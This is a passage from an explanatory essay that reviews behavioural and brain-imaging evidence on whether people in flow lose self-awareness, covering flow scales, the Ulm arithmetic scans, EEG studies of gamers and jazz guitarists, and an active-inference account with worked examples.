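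Moneta split the quotations into two sets and gave them to 393 workers in the United Kingdom. The "shallow" set described being involved, concentrating and being less aware of oneself. The "deep" set described shutting out the surroundings so completely that one might not notice the phone ringing or the house burning down. The shallow set was familiar to 265 people and the deep set to 148, and 130 recognised only the shallow one. People seem readier to say that they lose track of themselves and their problems than that they wouldn't notice the phone. But the shallow set also includes a mind that doesn't wander, so recognising it does not specifically show a loss of self-awareness.

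The Flow State Scale measures the nine components of flow separately, using 36 statements, four for each component, which people rate from 1 to 5 with a particular activity in mind. Jackson and Marsh (1996), in *Development and Validation of a Scale to Measure Optimal Experience*, gave it to 394 athletes, and their analysis supported nine distinct subscales. Millisecond, which makes psychological testing software, gives an example from the loss-of-self-consciousness subscale in its guide *Flow State*: "I was not concerned with what others may have been thinking of me." A nine-item short form has "I was not worried about what others were thinking of me." Mind Garden, the scale's publisher, defines this component in *Flow Scales* as a lack of worry about what others are thinking.

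These statements are about other people's opinions. A climber alone on a cliff could agree strongly with both while brooding about her age. So could the commuter planning dinner in an empty car. The commuter would probably also agree with an item Millisecond gives for merging, "I made the correct movements without thinking about trying to do so," so high scores on these two items would not distinguish the climber from the commuter. The subscale measures freedom from social self-consciousness, but the argument about consciousness needs evidence about self-awareness in general.

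If losing oneself is central to flow, its subscale should "load" strongly on overall flow. A loading near 1 means that people with high overall flow scores nearly always score high on that component, and a loading near 0 means that the two are unrelated. Von Felten and colleagues (2022), who tested a flow scale for video games, concluded that loss of self-consciousness and sense of control "seem to be problematic in general", whereas clear goals were a problem only for one game, *League of Legends*. The wording may be partly to blame, because someone playing alone at home has nobody to worry about, whether or not they are in flow. A weak loading does not show that people in flow keep thinking about themselves, but it makes a high total score poor evidence that they have stopped.

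### Asking afterwards and asking at the time

People usually fill in these scales after the activity. *Time Flies When You're Having Flow* argues that such reports depend on memory and are open to bias, and that nobody has yet identified a behavioural measure of flow. The study therefore tested 70 players' sense of time both during and after a virtual-reality game with three levels of difficulty.

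It is especially hard to remember that something was absent. A climber who reports that she had no thoughts about herself may have had a few and forgotten them, just as the commuter may have forgotten the red light. People also draw conclusions about an experience after they know how it turned out. One basketball player said that he could tell during an ordinary game whether he was shooting well, but that he could only tell he was having a "super game" after it ended. The result may have influenced his account of how the game felt. Moneta warns that because a standard scale gives everyone a score, someone who has never been in flow can get a moderate score just for having concentrated.

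Experience sampling avoids some of these problems by asking people at unpredictable moments what they are doing and feeling. In the original version, people carried a pager for a week. It went off eight times a day, and each time they rated things such as their concentration, their self-consciousness, the challenge of the activity and their skill in it.

In 1987 the psychologist Fausto Massimini and colleagues reported results from 47 high-school students in Milan. They sorted moments from the students' week into eight groups according to how challenge and skill compared with each student's weekly average, and counted moments when both were high as flow. Of the 18 qualities they looked at, 13 peaked in those moments, including involvement and a sense of control. But freedom from self-consciousness was highest when skill was high and challenge low, which they called relaxation, and lowest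 when challenge was high and skill low, which they called anxiety. In the moments they counted as flow, it was not reliably higher than the student's weekly average.

This fits Csikszentmihalyi's idea that people think about themselves when they feel threatened, since a student with nothing at stake has little to fear. It fits poorly with the idea that flow is especially good at removing self-consciousness. But the researchers inferred flow from challenge and skill without asking whether the students were absorbed. Ratings of self-consciousness also probably measure embarrassment more than thoughts about oneself, as the items on the Flow State Scale do.

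Experience sampling records are also likely to be sparsest for the deepest flow, because people could answer late or not at all if they were busy, as a climber halfway up a pitch or a surgeon in the middle of an operation would be. Ashinoff and Abu-Akel make a related point about hyperfocus, a state of total absorption that they think is the same thing as flow. They note that making people respond to something outside the task ends the state.

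Interrupting people to ask about their experience is less of a problem if the question is about the moment just before the interruption. Researchers would have to ask separately "Were you thinking about yourself?" and "Were you worried about what anyone thought of you?" If people in flow said no to both, and people doing an easy task said no only to the second, the claim that flow reduces reflective self-awareness would be much better supported than it is now.

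### The paradox of control

People in flow say that they feel in control but are not thinking about themselves. This seems paradoxical if feeling in control means thinking "I am in control of this." Waterman uses "paradox of control" differently, to mean the feeling of control in activities whose outcome is uncertain, such as rock climbing.

People in flow report both losing themselves and being in control. Csikszentmihalyi reconciles these reports by saying that people in flow mostly lack the worry about losing control that they have in ordinary life. A dancer told the interviewers, "I have no worries of failure." According to his 1975 account, the thought of having been in control tends to come later, when the person looks back and concludes that their skills were good enough. On this account the two reports mostly stop conflicting, because a climber can control her movements without thinking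 of herself as the one in control. These interviews can't establish whether she has some unreflective sense of control at the time, which is a question about pre-reflective self-awareness.

People can also feel in control when they are not. Roulette players feel that their skill affects the outcome, although it does not. Climbers who told Csikszentmihalyi that climbing the Matterhorn is safer than crossing a street in Manhattan had more reason to feel in control, since good preparation removes many of a mountain's dangers.

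Vuorre and Metcalfe (2016), in *The relation between the sense of agency and the experience of flow*, tested whether feeling in control and being in flow go together, and expected that they would. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling one's own actions. On the leading theory, the brain compares the expected result of a movement with the actual one, and people feel in control when the two match. Because people in flow feel that nothing resists them, their expected and actual results would seem to match perfectly.

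Two experiments used a computer game in which Xs and Os scrolled down the screen, and players moved a cursor with the mouse to catch the Xs and avoid the Os. Each round lasted 20 seconds, and the game ran at seven speeds. In the second experiment, 25 students played 21 rounds in which they rated how much in control they had felt, and another 21 in which they rated how much they had been "in the zone". Ratings of control fell as the game got faster. Ratings of being in the zone rose at first, peaked at middle speeds and then fell. Ratings of control also fell with speed in the first experiment, which had 14 other students.

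Players' ratings of control rose with the proportion of Xs they caught, while their ratings of being in the zone rose with the number caught. In a very slow round, a player might catch all three or four Xs and feel completely in control without feeling much in the zone. Both ratings rose when players thought they had done well. Students who generally felt more in control reported less flow overall, though Vuorre and Metcalfe say that this result needs more research. It conflicts with a 2008 study of the game Tetris, in which people who believed that their own efforts generally determine what happens to them were more prone to flow.

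These results do not rule out a sense of control in flow. Csikszentmihalyi had already said that people enjoy exercising control in difficult situations more than simply having it, and a very slow game is not difficult. In the Milan data, control was highest in the moments counted as flow. The results may differ because people in daily life tend to take on hard things they are good at, whereas the game became harder without the players getting better.

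The experiment has two limitations. The description of being in the zone that players read beforehand mentioned focus, involvement and enjoyment but not a loss of self. Players also rated their control after each round, and judging control in retrospect is different from feeling in control while acting. Still, the results show that people can feel most in control when a task is easy, so the commuter probably feels more in control of his car than the climber does of her climb.

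### Clutch states and zoning out

Some excellent performances feel effortful. The sport psychologist Christian Swann and colleagues interviewed professional golfers about theirs and found two patterns. The first, "letting it happen", is flow. The second, "making it happen", is a clutch state, in which a player under pressure deliberately tries harder and concentrates. A golfer who needs a par at the last hole to win might be absorbed and confident, as in flow, but also aware of the score and the strain.

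The evidence for clutch states also consists of interviews after the event, and clutch states are not sharply distinct from flow. The marathon swimmer who kept thinking about her stroke, speeding up and easing off, may have been closer to a clutch state than to flow. Csikszentmihalyi warns that flow only seems effortless. It often takes strenuous exertion or highly disciplined thinking, and any lapse in concentration ends it. If people can also perform superbly while deliberately managing their own effort, then good performance in flow does not prove that deliberate control gets in the way.

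Zoning out differs from flow in other respects. Waterman applies the nine components of flow to a driver on a familiar road. The driver has a goal, gets feedback and is in control, because his skill far exceeds what the road demands. He has no real challenge, does not concentrate, cannot merge with an action he is not attending to, and would rather have arrived already. Time may pass quickly for him too, because his wandering thoughts distract him from keeping track of it, just as the climb distracts the climber. A report that time flew by is therefore not enough to show that someone was in flow. Waterman leaves open whether the driver's thoughts are about himself.

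One of Csikszentmihalyi's examples shows why it is worth separating routine from mind-wandering. The physicist Heinz Maier-Leibnitz passed the time in dull lectures by tapping his fingers in a fixed pattern of 888 taps. With practice, three rounds took almost exactly twelve minutes. The tapping needed so little attention that he could think about physics meanwhile, but whenever he turned his attention to his fingers he knew exactly where he was in the pattern, so he could time his trains of thought.

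The table compares the three states separately, although a commuter is often in the last two at once. The entries on memory are the least certain. The interviews and scales did not test how much people remember, so these entries rest largely on Logan's theory that people store what they attend to.

| | Attention to the task | Self-directed thought | Effort | Later memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Nearly complete | Little, by people's own account | Often great, but it feels slight | Probably good for the task, poor for the surroundings and for how long it took |
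| Routine | Light and sporadic | Varies, since the task leaves room for it | Low | Poor for any single occasion |
| Mind-wandering | Low | Often high, but thoughts may be about anything | Usually low | Poor for the task, perhaps better for the thoughts |

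## Brain activity in flow and the evidence for reduced self-monitoring

A climber's report that she forgot herself depends on her memory and on how the interviewer worded the question, so several research groups have looked for the loss of self in the brain. They have looked mostly in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. Its medial part belongs to the default mode network, which is often active when people think about themselves, and its lateral parts belong largely to the executive control network. Less medial activity in flow would fit a climber who has stopped thinking about herself, while less lateral activity would suggest that she has also stopped supervising her actions, which would make her more like the commuter.

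### Hypofrontality and synchronization

In 2004 the neuroscientist Arne Dietrich proposed that flow requires transient hypofrontality, a temporary drop in prefrontal activity. According to *Peripheral-physiological and neural correlates of the flow experience while playing video games* (2020), Dietrich divides the brain's information processing into two systems. The explicit system follows rules that people can put into words, depends on the frontal lobes and has access to conscious awareness. The implicit system holds skills that people cannot put into words and depends mainly on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. A pianist plays a practised scale with the implicit system but needs the explicit one to explain the fingering to a pupil. Dietrich thinks people enter flow only when the brain inhibits the explicit system, so the skill can run without interference.

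On this view, the climber acts skilfully while the system linked to conscious awareness is largely inactive, which is close to steps 3 and 4 of the argument. If Dietrich is right, activity should fall across the prefrontal cortex, in both its lateral and medial parts.

René Weber and colleagues proposed the main rival, the synchronization theory, in 2009. They started from the psychologist Michael Posner's division of attention into alerting (staying ready), orienting (selecting what to attend to) and executive control. In their theory, flow arises when the attention networks synchronize with the brain's reward networks, which include the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives most of their input. They regard this synchronized state as energy-efficient, which would explain why a hard task can feel effortless. If they are right, lateral prefrontal activity should stay high in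 flow and rise and fall together with activity in the reward networks.

The theory was not mainly about the medial cortex, but Weber's group later linked default mode activity to tasks that are too easy or too hard for the player. Low medial activity in flow therefore fits both theories, which makes the lateral cortex the better place to test them against each other.

### Mental arithmetic at Ulm

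Martin Ulrich, Georg Grön and their colleagues at Ulm University in Germany have run the most systematic series of scans. They chose mental arithmetic because a computer can adjust its difficulty precisely. *Role of the right anterior insula for the emergence of flow* (Ulrich, Niemann and Grön, 2022) describes the current version of the task. A sum appears on a screen inside the scanner, and the participant has up to ten seconds to solve it and enter the answer with a trackball.

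In the boredom condition, the sums are like 102 + 5. In the flow condition, they start at a level the researchers estimated for each person in a four-minute practice session, then get one level harder after each correct answer and one level easier after each wrong one. One level up from 104 + 7 might be 104 + 17, and the next might be 104 + 17 + 6. The overload condition starts three levels above the person's estimated level and never drops below that starting point.

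The rule for the flow condition has a predictable result. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the average change in level after each sum is

p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

which is zero when p is one half. The difficulty therefore settles where the person gets about half the sums right, so the outcome of each sum is about as uncertain as it can be. Katahira and colleagues (2018), in *EEG Correlates of the Flow State*, used a version of the task and recorded 99.7 per cent correct answers in boredom, 54.4 per cent in flow and 16.9 per cent in overload. A climber who fell off at every second move would probably not describe herself as in flow.

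The first Ulm study, published in 2014, scanned 27 men with perfusion imaging, which measures blood flow in the brain. The men did each condition in three blocks of about three minutes. In the flow condition, activity was higher in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a lateral prefrontal region, and in the putamen, a part of the striatum involved in movement and reward. It was lower in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the amygdala, which is involved in emotional arousal. The researchers interpreted the decrease in the medial prefrontal cortex as a sign that the men were thinking less about themselves.

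Their next study, of 23 men, used the more common form of functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen levels, and cut the blocks to 30 seconds, with nine per condition. Barnett and Vasiu (2026) summarise the results in *Enhanced functional connectivity between the default mode network and executive control network*. Medial prefrontal and amygdala activity fell again in the flow condition, as did activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, another core region of the default mode network. Activity rose in the inferior frontal gyrus on both sides and in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex that helps to register what matters at the moment.

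In *The neural signatures of the psychological construct "flow"* (2022), Ulrich, Niemann and Grön repeated the experiment with 41 new men. They measured their success with a replication Bayes factor:

replication Bayes factor = probability of the new data if the original effect is real ÷ probability of the new data if there is no effect

The medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala, the ventral striatum and regions along the cingulate cortex showed a U shape, with lower activity in flow than in the other two conditions taken together. Parts of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex), the anterior insula and the parietal cortex showed the reverse. The evidence for both patterns was "decisive", which is what researchers usually call a Bayes factor above 100. A Bayes factor of 1 would mean that the new data favour neither possibility. Barnett and Vasiu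 note that the researchers used an approximation that may make the Bayes factors too large.

The replication counts against a general version of hypofrontality, because lateral prefrontal activity rose. It also fits poorly with the synchronization theory, because the ventral striatum, which is part of the reward system, was less active in the flow condition. Ulrich and colleagues then examined coupling between regions in the same 41 men. In flow, the right anterior insula was coupled more strongly with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and less strongly with the ventral striatum. Its coupling with the medial prefrontal cortex did not change, so the insula does not seem to cause the decrease in medial prefrontal activity.

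### How much of the U is there?

The statistical test for a U shape adds the activity in boredom and overload and subtracts twice the activity in flow:

U = B − 2F + O

Suppose a region's activity is 10 in boredom, 6 in flow and 6 in overload. U is then 4, although the region was no quieter in flow than in overload, so a positive U can come entirely from the boredom condition. In the 2014 study, medial activity was lower in flow than in both other conditions, but a later analysis of the 30-second study gives a reason for doubt.

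Ulrich, Keller and Grön (2016), in *Dorsal Raphe Nucleus Down-Regulates Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Experience of Flow*, suspected that medial prefrontal activity is pushed down by the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem that sends serotonin to much of the brain. They fitted 64 models of how the regions might influence one another and averaged the models that fitted best. The estimated influence of the raphe on the medial prefrontal cortex was −0.16 in boredom, −0.52 in flow and −0.41 in overload, where a more negative number means a stronger downward push. The gap of 0.36 between flow and boredom was statistically significant, but the gap of 0.11 between flow and overload was not.

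These estimates are rough because no model was clearly better than the others, the researchers represented each brain region by one point in the scan, and they suspected that 30 seconds was too short for the network to settle. Still, the estimates suggest that hard sums in general reduce medial activity, whether or not they suit the person's skill.

Men whose medial cortex seemed to be more strongly suppressed by the raphe in flow, compared with the other conditions, tended to score higher on a "flow index" (a correlation of 0.60). The index combined their agreement with three statements: that they would like to do more sums of the same kind, that the difficulty suited their ability, and that they had been thrilled. None of the statements mentions the self. The nine questions in the 2014 study, on topics such as involvement, boredom, focus and the sense of time, also did not ask whether people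 had been thinking about themselves. The Ulm studies therefore connect medial activity with liking a well-matched task, and the connection with self-awareness comes from other research on the region.

### Demanding perception and video games

If hard tasks generally lower medial activity, it should also fall in people who are busy but not in flow. Ilan Goldberg, Michal Harel and Rafael Malach published an experiment of this kind in 2006. Scientific American reports that they scanned nine people during tasks involving either intense sensory stimulation or self-reflection. Regions active in self-reflection were largely suppressed during perception, and vice versa. The researchers described a "complete segregation" between the two patterns.

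They took this as evidence against the idea that perception needs an inner observer, a part of the brain that watches what the rest perceives. The sample of nine people is small, and the result rests on brain activity rather than on what the participants said they experienced. But people concentrating hard on pictures or sounds are plainly conscious of something. If self-related regions can be less active during such concentration, then low activity in them is weak evidence that a climber in flow has lost consciousness, as step 4 requires. It is also weak evidence of flow, since nobody suggests that the nine participants were in flow.

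Huskey, Craighead and colleagues, including Weber, tested the synchronization theory in *Does intrinsic reward motivate cognitive control?* (2018). Players used a cursor to collect targets in a video game while avoiding asteroids, and had to press a button whenever an occasional signal appeared. The game was too easy, too hard or balanced against the player's skill. The researchers first tried the method on more than 300 students outside the scanner, then scanned 18 others, most of them women. Players responded to the signal most slowly in the balanced game, presumably because the game was taking up more of their attention, and they also found it the most rewarding.

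Medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate activity was higher in the easy game than in the balanced one, but it was not higher in the hard game. Only the Ulm pattern's difference between flow and boredom therefore reappeared in this different task, with a mostly female sample. One explanation is that the hard game kept people busy, since they responded to the signal nearly as slowly as in the balanced game. People who get five out of six sums wrong may instead give up or start thinking about how badly they are doing.

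Lateral prefrontal activity was higher in the balanced game than in the easy one, as the synchronization theory predicts. This contradicts general hypofrontality. The evidence for coupling with reward regions is weaker. When Huskey and colleagues started their analysis from the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, they found stronger coupling with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in the balanced game. They did not find this link when they started from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and starting from the putamen gave no significant result. *Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies* (2026) nevertheless describes the coupling as one between the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the putamen.

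Alameda, Sanabria and Ciria (2022), in *The brain in flow*, note that a second analysis of the same 18 players found no stronger connection between the control and reward networks as a whole. Huskey's more recent work examines how the whole brain is organised. According to UC Davis, his university, it associates flow with a "modular" arrangement, in which groups of regions connect densely among themselves and sparsely with others, and does not support the idea of a single flow region.

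Other game studies fit neither theory neatly. For *Neural contributions to flow experience during video game playing* (2012), Klasen, Weber and colleagues scanned 13 men as they freely played a shooting game, then marked the moments in the recordings when the conditions for flow seemed to hold. Activity at those moments was higher in regions for touch and movement and in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. In 2019, Ju and Wallraven found higher default mode activity in 31 players, the opposite of the Ulm result. Alameda and colleagues object that in both studies nobody asked the players whether they had been in flow.

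### The lateral cortex without a scanner

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull. People can sit at a desk and play a game during the measurement, but the light reaches only the surface of the brain, so the method can measure activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex but provides little information about the deeper medial regions.

Alameda and colleagues found five such studies. In three, people played Tetris at different speeds and reported more flow when the speed suited their skill than when the game was easy. Prefrontal activity rose in two of these studies and was unrelated to flow in the third, which had the largest sample of the three, 35 students. In a fourth study, of a music game, prefrontal activity rose along with people's ratings of flow. The fifth, in which 60 young adults had to think of words, was the only one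 in which prefrontal activity fell as reported flow increased.

This is weak evidence for higher lateral activity in flow, but it is hard to reconcile with a prefrontal shutdown. One of the Tetris studies, which also used Pong, has another result relevant to the commuter. According to Barnett and Vasiu, when the difficulty suited the players, they had fewer thoughts unrelated to the task, and activity rose in the right lateral prefrontal and parietal regions that support attention. Fewer stray thoughts probably meant fewer thoughts about themselves, though the researchers did not count those separately.

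Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical rhythms from the scalp, tracking changes by the millisecond but locating them poorly. Katahira and colleagues found stronger theta rhythms (about four to eight cycles a second) over the frontal lobes during flow and overload than during boredom. Theta at those sites usually accompanies mental effort. *Physiological assessment of the psychological flow state using wearable devices* (2025) reports nearly the reverse, with theta rising roughly sixfold during boredom and much less during flow. The tasks and equipment differed, so both results may be right, but together they show no consistent theta pattern for flow.

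Two older EEG studies examined flow as it came and went. In one, 11 ultramarathon runners rated their flow at intervals over six hours. Flow rose in the first hour and then declined, while a frontal rhythm that the researchers took as a measure of prefrontal activity fell after the first hour and stayed low. Runners with a larger drop in this rhythm did not report more flow. Both results are evidence against the idea that a drop in frontal activity produces flow. In the other study, 29 people played a shooting game for an hour and afterwards marked the periods when they had been in flow. These periods averaged about eight minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the blocks in the later Ulm studies. During flow, the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, responded less to tones that the players had been told to ignore.

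The newest studies offer new methods but few answers. Lingelbach and Vorreuther, in *Shielding the Mind With Flow* (2025), distinguished flow from both underload and overload using EEG patterns alone, so flow is probably more than a midpoint between the two, but this does not show whether the difference involves the self. *Investigation of flow state occurrence during robotic virtual reality operations* (2025) found stronger theta over the right frontal lobe in surgeons who did better on simulated operations, another result that is hard to reconcile with a frontal shutdown. Tasnim, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026), in *Theta oscillations are associated with movement during choreographed and improvised dance*, studied professional street dancers who reported a great deal of flow, but only two of the six wore EEG caps.

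### Jazz guitarists

The best evidence for hypofrontality comes from music. In 2024 David Rosen and colleagues recorded EEG from 32 jazz guitarists, some much more experienced than others, while they improvised. The players rated how much flow they felt, and the researchers compared improvisations with high and low ratings. This avoids the main problem with the arithmetic task, because the comparison depends on the flow players reported, not on how hard the researchers made the task.

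Barnett and Vasiu report lower frontal activity in the high-flow improvisations, and changes in hearing and vision regions that suggest closer attention to the music. According to PsyPost's *Scientists team up with jazz musicians to reveal the neuroscience of creative flow*, experienced players also showed less activity in key parts of the default mode network during high flow, while less experienced players showed little flow-related brain activity. Rosen's group interpreted the pattern as experts "letting go" of control over a skill they had mastered.

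The extent of the frontal decrease is less clear. Barnett and Vasiu describe a decrease in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but their account of the study draws partly on press coverage, and EEG does not separate neighbouring regions well. Faller (2026), in *Neuroscience of Improvisation Across Music and Other Domains*, cites a scan of 39 pianists in which those with more experience of improvising had stronger connections between the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides and regions that plan movement. An experienced improviser's control regions may be less active but still well connected to other regions involved in the task, in which case "letting go" would be a misleading description.

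If the lateral decrease in the guitarists is real, expertise could explain it. The arithmetic participants were students solving sums at the limit of their ability, while the guitarists had years of practice. Barnett and Vasiu suggest that novices need the lateral cortex to keep up, whereas experts can rely on it less. This would preserve a limited form of Dietrich's hypothesis for highly practised skills, but it would contradict his proposal that hypofrontality is a prerequisite for flow.

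### Trying to switch flow on

Transcranial direct current stimulation could in principle show whether a change in the prefrontal cortex causes flow or follows from it, which scans and recordings cannot do. It passes a weak current through the scalp to make the cortex beneath more or less excitable. Alameda and colleagues found two studies that used it.

In 2018 the Ulm group applied the current over the medial prefrontal cortex of 22 people while they did the arithmetic task. People felt the same amount of flow whether the current was meant to raise medial activity, lower it or do nothing. The researchers afterwards divided the participants by how much flow they had felt without stimulation and found some differences in the amygdala, but dividing participants after the fact often produces differences by chance.

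Gold and Ciorciari (2019) instead aimed to lower activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and raise it in the right parietal cortex. Both 11 experienced gamers and 21 other people reported more flow while playing Tetris after real stimulation than after sham stimulation. This favours Dietrich's theory, since the two theories disagree about the lateral cortex. But the researchers stimulated two regions at once, so the parietal stimulation may have caused the effect, and other researchers have often failed to reproduce the effects of this kind of stimulation. Gold and Ciorciari later proposed a compromise theory, in which frontal regions still issue the commands in flow but the cerebellum carries them out using models built through practice.

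### Two reviews that disagree

Alameda and colleagues reviewed 25 studies with 471 participants and called the evidence "sparse and inconclusive". Barnett and Vasiu reviewed nine studies and concluded that flow consistently lowers activity in core default mode regions and raises it in control regions, and that the two networks become more closely connected during flow.

The reviews disagree partly because they included different studies. Alameda and colleagues included every method and asked whether the results agreed, and for the prefrontal cortex as a whole they did not. Barnett and Vasiu looked for studies of the default mode and executive control networks, and two of their nine did not induce flow. One scanned people while they thought up unusual uses for everyday objects, and the other predicted creativity from scans of people at rest. These two studies of creative thinking supply most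 of the evidence that the default mode and control networks cooperate in flow. Huskey and colleagues offer a little support from a video game study, in which the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more strongly coupled with some midline regions at the back of the brain during the balanced version of the game.

Four of the remaining seven studies come from Ulm, and two of those four used the same 41 men. The fNIRS study could not measure the medial regions. The decrease that Barnett and Vasiu call "consistent" therefore comes from three groups of male students doing arithmetic, Huskey's 18 players and the guitarists.

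Such samples are typical of the field. More than half of the studies that Alameda and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 20 participants, and men made up 72.6 per cent of participants overall. Some researchers excluded women to avoid variation from the menstrual cycle, but Alameda and colleagues find this reason unconvincing. The Ulm group says that its results have yet to be replicated in women.

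A larger problem is that most researchers treat a balance of challenge and skill as if it were flow, although the interviews and daily-life ratings suggested that people can have the balance without the experience. *Flow state and autonomic response patterns during sensory rejection tasks* (2025) gives a recent example. Fifteen people added single digits under instructions meant to keep them motivated, and 12 of them scored below the midpoint when asked whether their sense of time had changed. The researchers concluded that the task had probably not produced flow. The task at Ulm was harder, but the participants there lay in a noisy scanner and got half their sums wrong, so they may not have experienced flow either.

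The balance between difficulty and skill also affects how hard people try. Alameda and colleagues cite a study in which effort was greatest at middling difficulty, because people do not need to try at easy tasks and give up on impossible ones. Greater lateral prefrontal activity in the "flow" condition could therefore reflect effort. *Disentangling the effects of task difficulty and effort on flow experience* (2025) varied difficulty and effort separately in a visual task, proposing that both contribute to the feeling of flow. If they do, comparing brain scans at three levels of difficulty cannot separate their effects.

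### From a quiet region to a quiet self

The step from less medial activity to less self-awareness is a reverse inference. Researchers know that a region is active when people think about themselves, see that it is less active in flow, and conclude that people in flow think less about themselves. How good this inference is depends on how often the region goes quiet for other reasons. If S is "this person is thinking less about themselves" and M is "medial activity has fallen", Bayes' theorem gives

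P(S | M) = P(M | S) × P(S) ÷ [P(M | S) × P(S) + P(M | not S) × P(not S)]

A fall in medial activity is probably only weak evidence that a person is thinking less about themselves, because medial activity falls during many demanding tasks. Default mode activity can also rise when people apply a rule they have just learned, as it did in the card-sorting experiment, with no sign that they were thinking about themselves. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a person is or is not thinking less about themselves, and that medial activity falls in 90 per cent of cases when they are. If it falls in only 10 per cent of the other cases, seeing it fall raises the probability from 50 to 90 per cent. If it falls in 60 per cent of the other cases, which is probably closer to the truth, the probability rises only to 60 per cent.

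People report forgetting themselves during flow, and brain scans show decreased activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. Together, these findings support reduced self-monitoring more strongly than the scans alone. They also have different weaknesses. The reports depend on memory, and the medial prefrontal cortex has many functions, so decreased activity there may not reflect reduced self-monitoring. However, studies have rarely collected both kinds of evidence from the same people at the same time.

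The best-supported finding is a selective decrease in medial prefrontal activity during flow, compared with an easy, boring task. Studies have found this decrease during arithmetic and a video game, in men and in a mostly female group, and in guitarists whose flow varied while the task stayed the same. It is doubtful that activity is also lower than during a task that is too hard, and the decrease may occur in any absorbing activity, not only in flow. The evidence does not support a general frontal shutdown, because lateral prefrontal regions were more active in most studies that measured them. The main exceptions are a word-finding task and perhaps expert improvisation.

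The lateral result matters more than the medial one for the argument about consciousness. If the climber's control regions are as active as those of the people in these studies, flow is a bad example of skilled action without supervision. But activity in those regions alone does not show that she is conscious of supervising anything.

Alameda and colleagues recommend recording the same people in several sessions at the same difficulty and comparing periods when they were in flow with periods when they were not. Players could draw a curve of their flow over time after each session, which would avoid interrupting them during play. If they also drew a curve of how much they had been thinking about themselves, researchers could see which curve medial activity follows.

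## Which kinds of self-awareness flow takes away

Lower medial prefrontal activity suggests that people in flow think less about themselves, but it cannot show which thoughts have stopped or why. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues try to explain both. They argue that people in flow stop picturing themselves at other times and thinking of themselves as a certain kind of person, but keep a bodily sense that they are the ones acting.

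Climbers say their sense of self fades in flow. This is puzzling, because if people feel in control when their movements turn out as expected, a climber's sense of self ought to grow stronger when her hands go where she means them to go.

Their explanation uses active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by Karl Friston, a neuroscientist in the group. In this theory, people can respond to a prediction error by changing either the prediction or the world. A climber who expects a firm grip but feels her fingers slipping can either give up the expectation or make it come true by squeezing harder.

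### The account step by step

The process begins before the first move, when the climber recognises the kind of granite wall she has practised on for years. This cues a mental habit that makes her predictions more precise. She becomes confident about what her actions will do (if she shifts her weight onto her left foot, her right hand will reach the flake) and about what she will see and feel when they succeed. She therefore has little to find out before she acts.

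This description also fits a hungry person sitting down to dinner, but the climber's task is much harder. She has to respond immediately to small changes, as a violinist does when a note is slightly off or a surfer does when the wave steepens. This requires her to give high precision to her current sensory signals, which in active inference amounts to attending to them. If the route is hard enough, she has almost no attention left for anything else. Picking up a coffee cup is also skilled and unreflective, but it takes so little attention that people can plan lunch while doing it.

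Difficulty also shortens her planning. She knows what the next move will do, but she cannot see far beyond it because everything depends on how that move goes. This uncertainty would normally make people stop and look for information. She carries on because training has taught her that she will know what to do when the next moment comes, and each new position cues the next move. She has a good deal of outcome uncertainty but very little action uncertainty. A contemporary dancer whom the group quotes described the same thing, saying "I do not need to think a few steps ahead".

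The climber stops having thoughts about herself while climbing for two reasons. First, people often picture themselves in the future when they plan a holiday or dread an exam, but she is not planning that far ahead. Second, to think "I'm too old for this", she would need spare attention and something like a sentence in her head. She could have both kinds of thought again as soon as she reached a ledge. The group's answer to the puzzle is that the climb keeps giving her evidence that she is in control, but she does not use it to form thoughts about herself.

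### Expected free energy

Active inference also describes how people choose what to do. They favour the course of action with the lowest expected free energy, which is the sum of two terms:

G(u) = risk + ambiguity

risk = Σ Q(o | u) × ln[Q(o | u) ÷ P(o | c)]

ambiguity = −(average of ln Q(o | s, u))

Here u is a course of action, such as reaching for the next hold, and G(u) is its expected free energy. The letter o stands for an outcome the climber might observe, such as feeling the hold take her weight, and s for the state of the world that produces it, such as whether the hold is sound. Q(o | u) is the probability she gives to an outcome if she takes the action, and Q(o | s, u) is the probability she gives it if the world is also in state s. The theory treats preferences as probabilities too, so P(o | c), where c stands for her preferences, is high for outcomes she wants. Σ is the sum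 over all outcomes, ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is over the states and outcomes she expects from the action.

Risk measures how far the outcomes she expects are from the ones she prefers. Suppose that her preferences give 0.99 to holding on and 0.01 to slipping. An expert who expects to hold on with a probability of 0.95 has a risk of

0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.99) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.01) ≈ −0.039 + 0.080 ≈ 0.04 nats

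A nat is a unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits. A novice with the same preferences who gives herself an even chance has a risk of

0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.01) ≈ −0.342 + 1.956 ≈ 1.61 nats

Ambiguity measures how little she would learn from the outcome about the state of the world. Ambiguity is zero if sound holds always feel solid and loose ones never do. If lichen covers the rock and both kinds feel solid half the time, ambiguity is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

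Rearranging the equation gives G as minus the information an action will bring, minus the value of its likely outcomes. If there is no ambiguity, trying the hold would bring the novice 0.69 nats of information and the expert only 0.20. The novice therefore has more to gain by exploring, while the expert has more reason to simply go up. According to Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues, flow requires the expert's position, in which there is no longer a trade-off between acting and finding out.

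### How flow differs from habit on this account

Habit comes in when the theory turns these scores into a choice:

Q(u) = σ(E − G)

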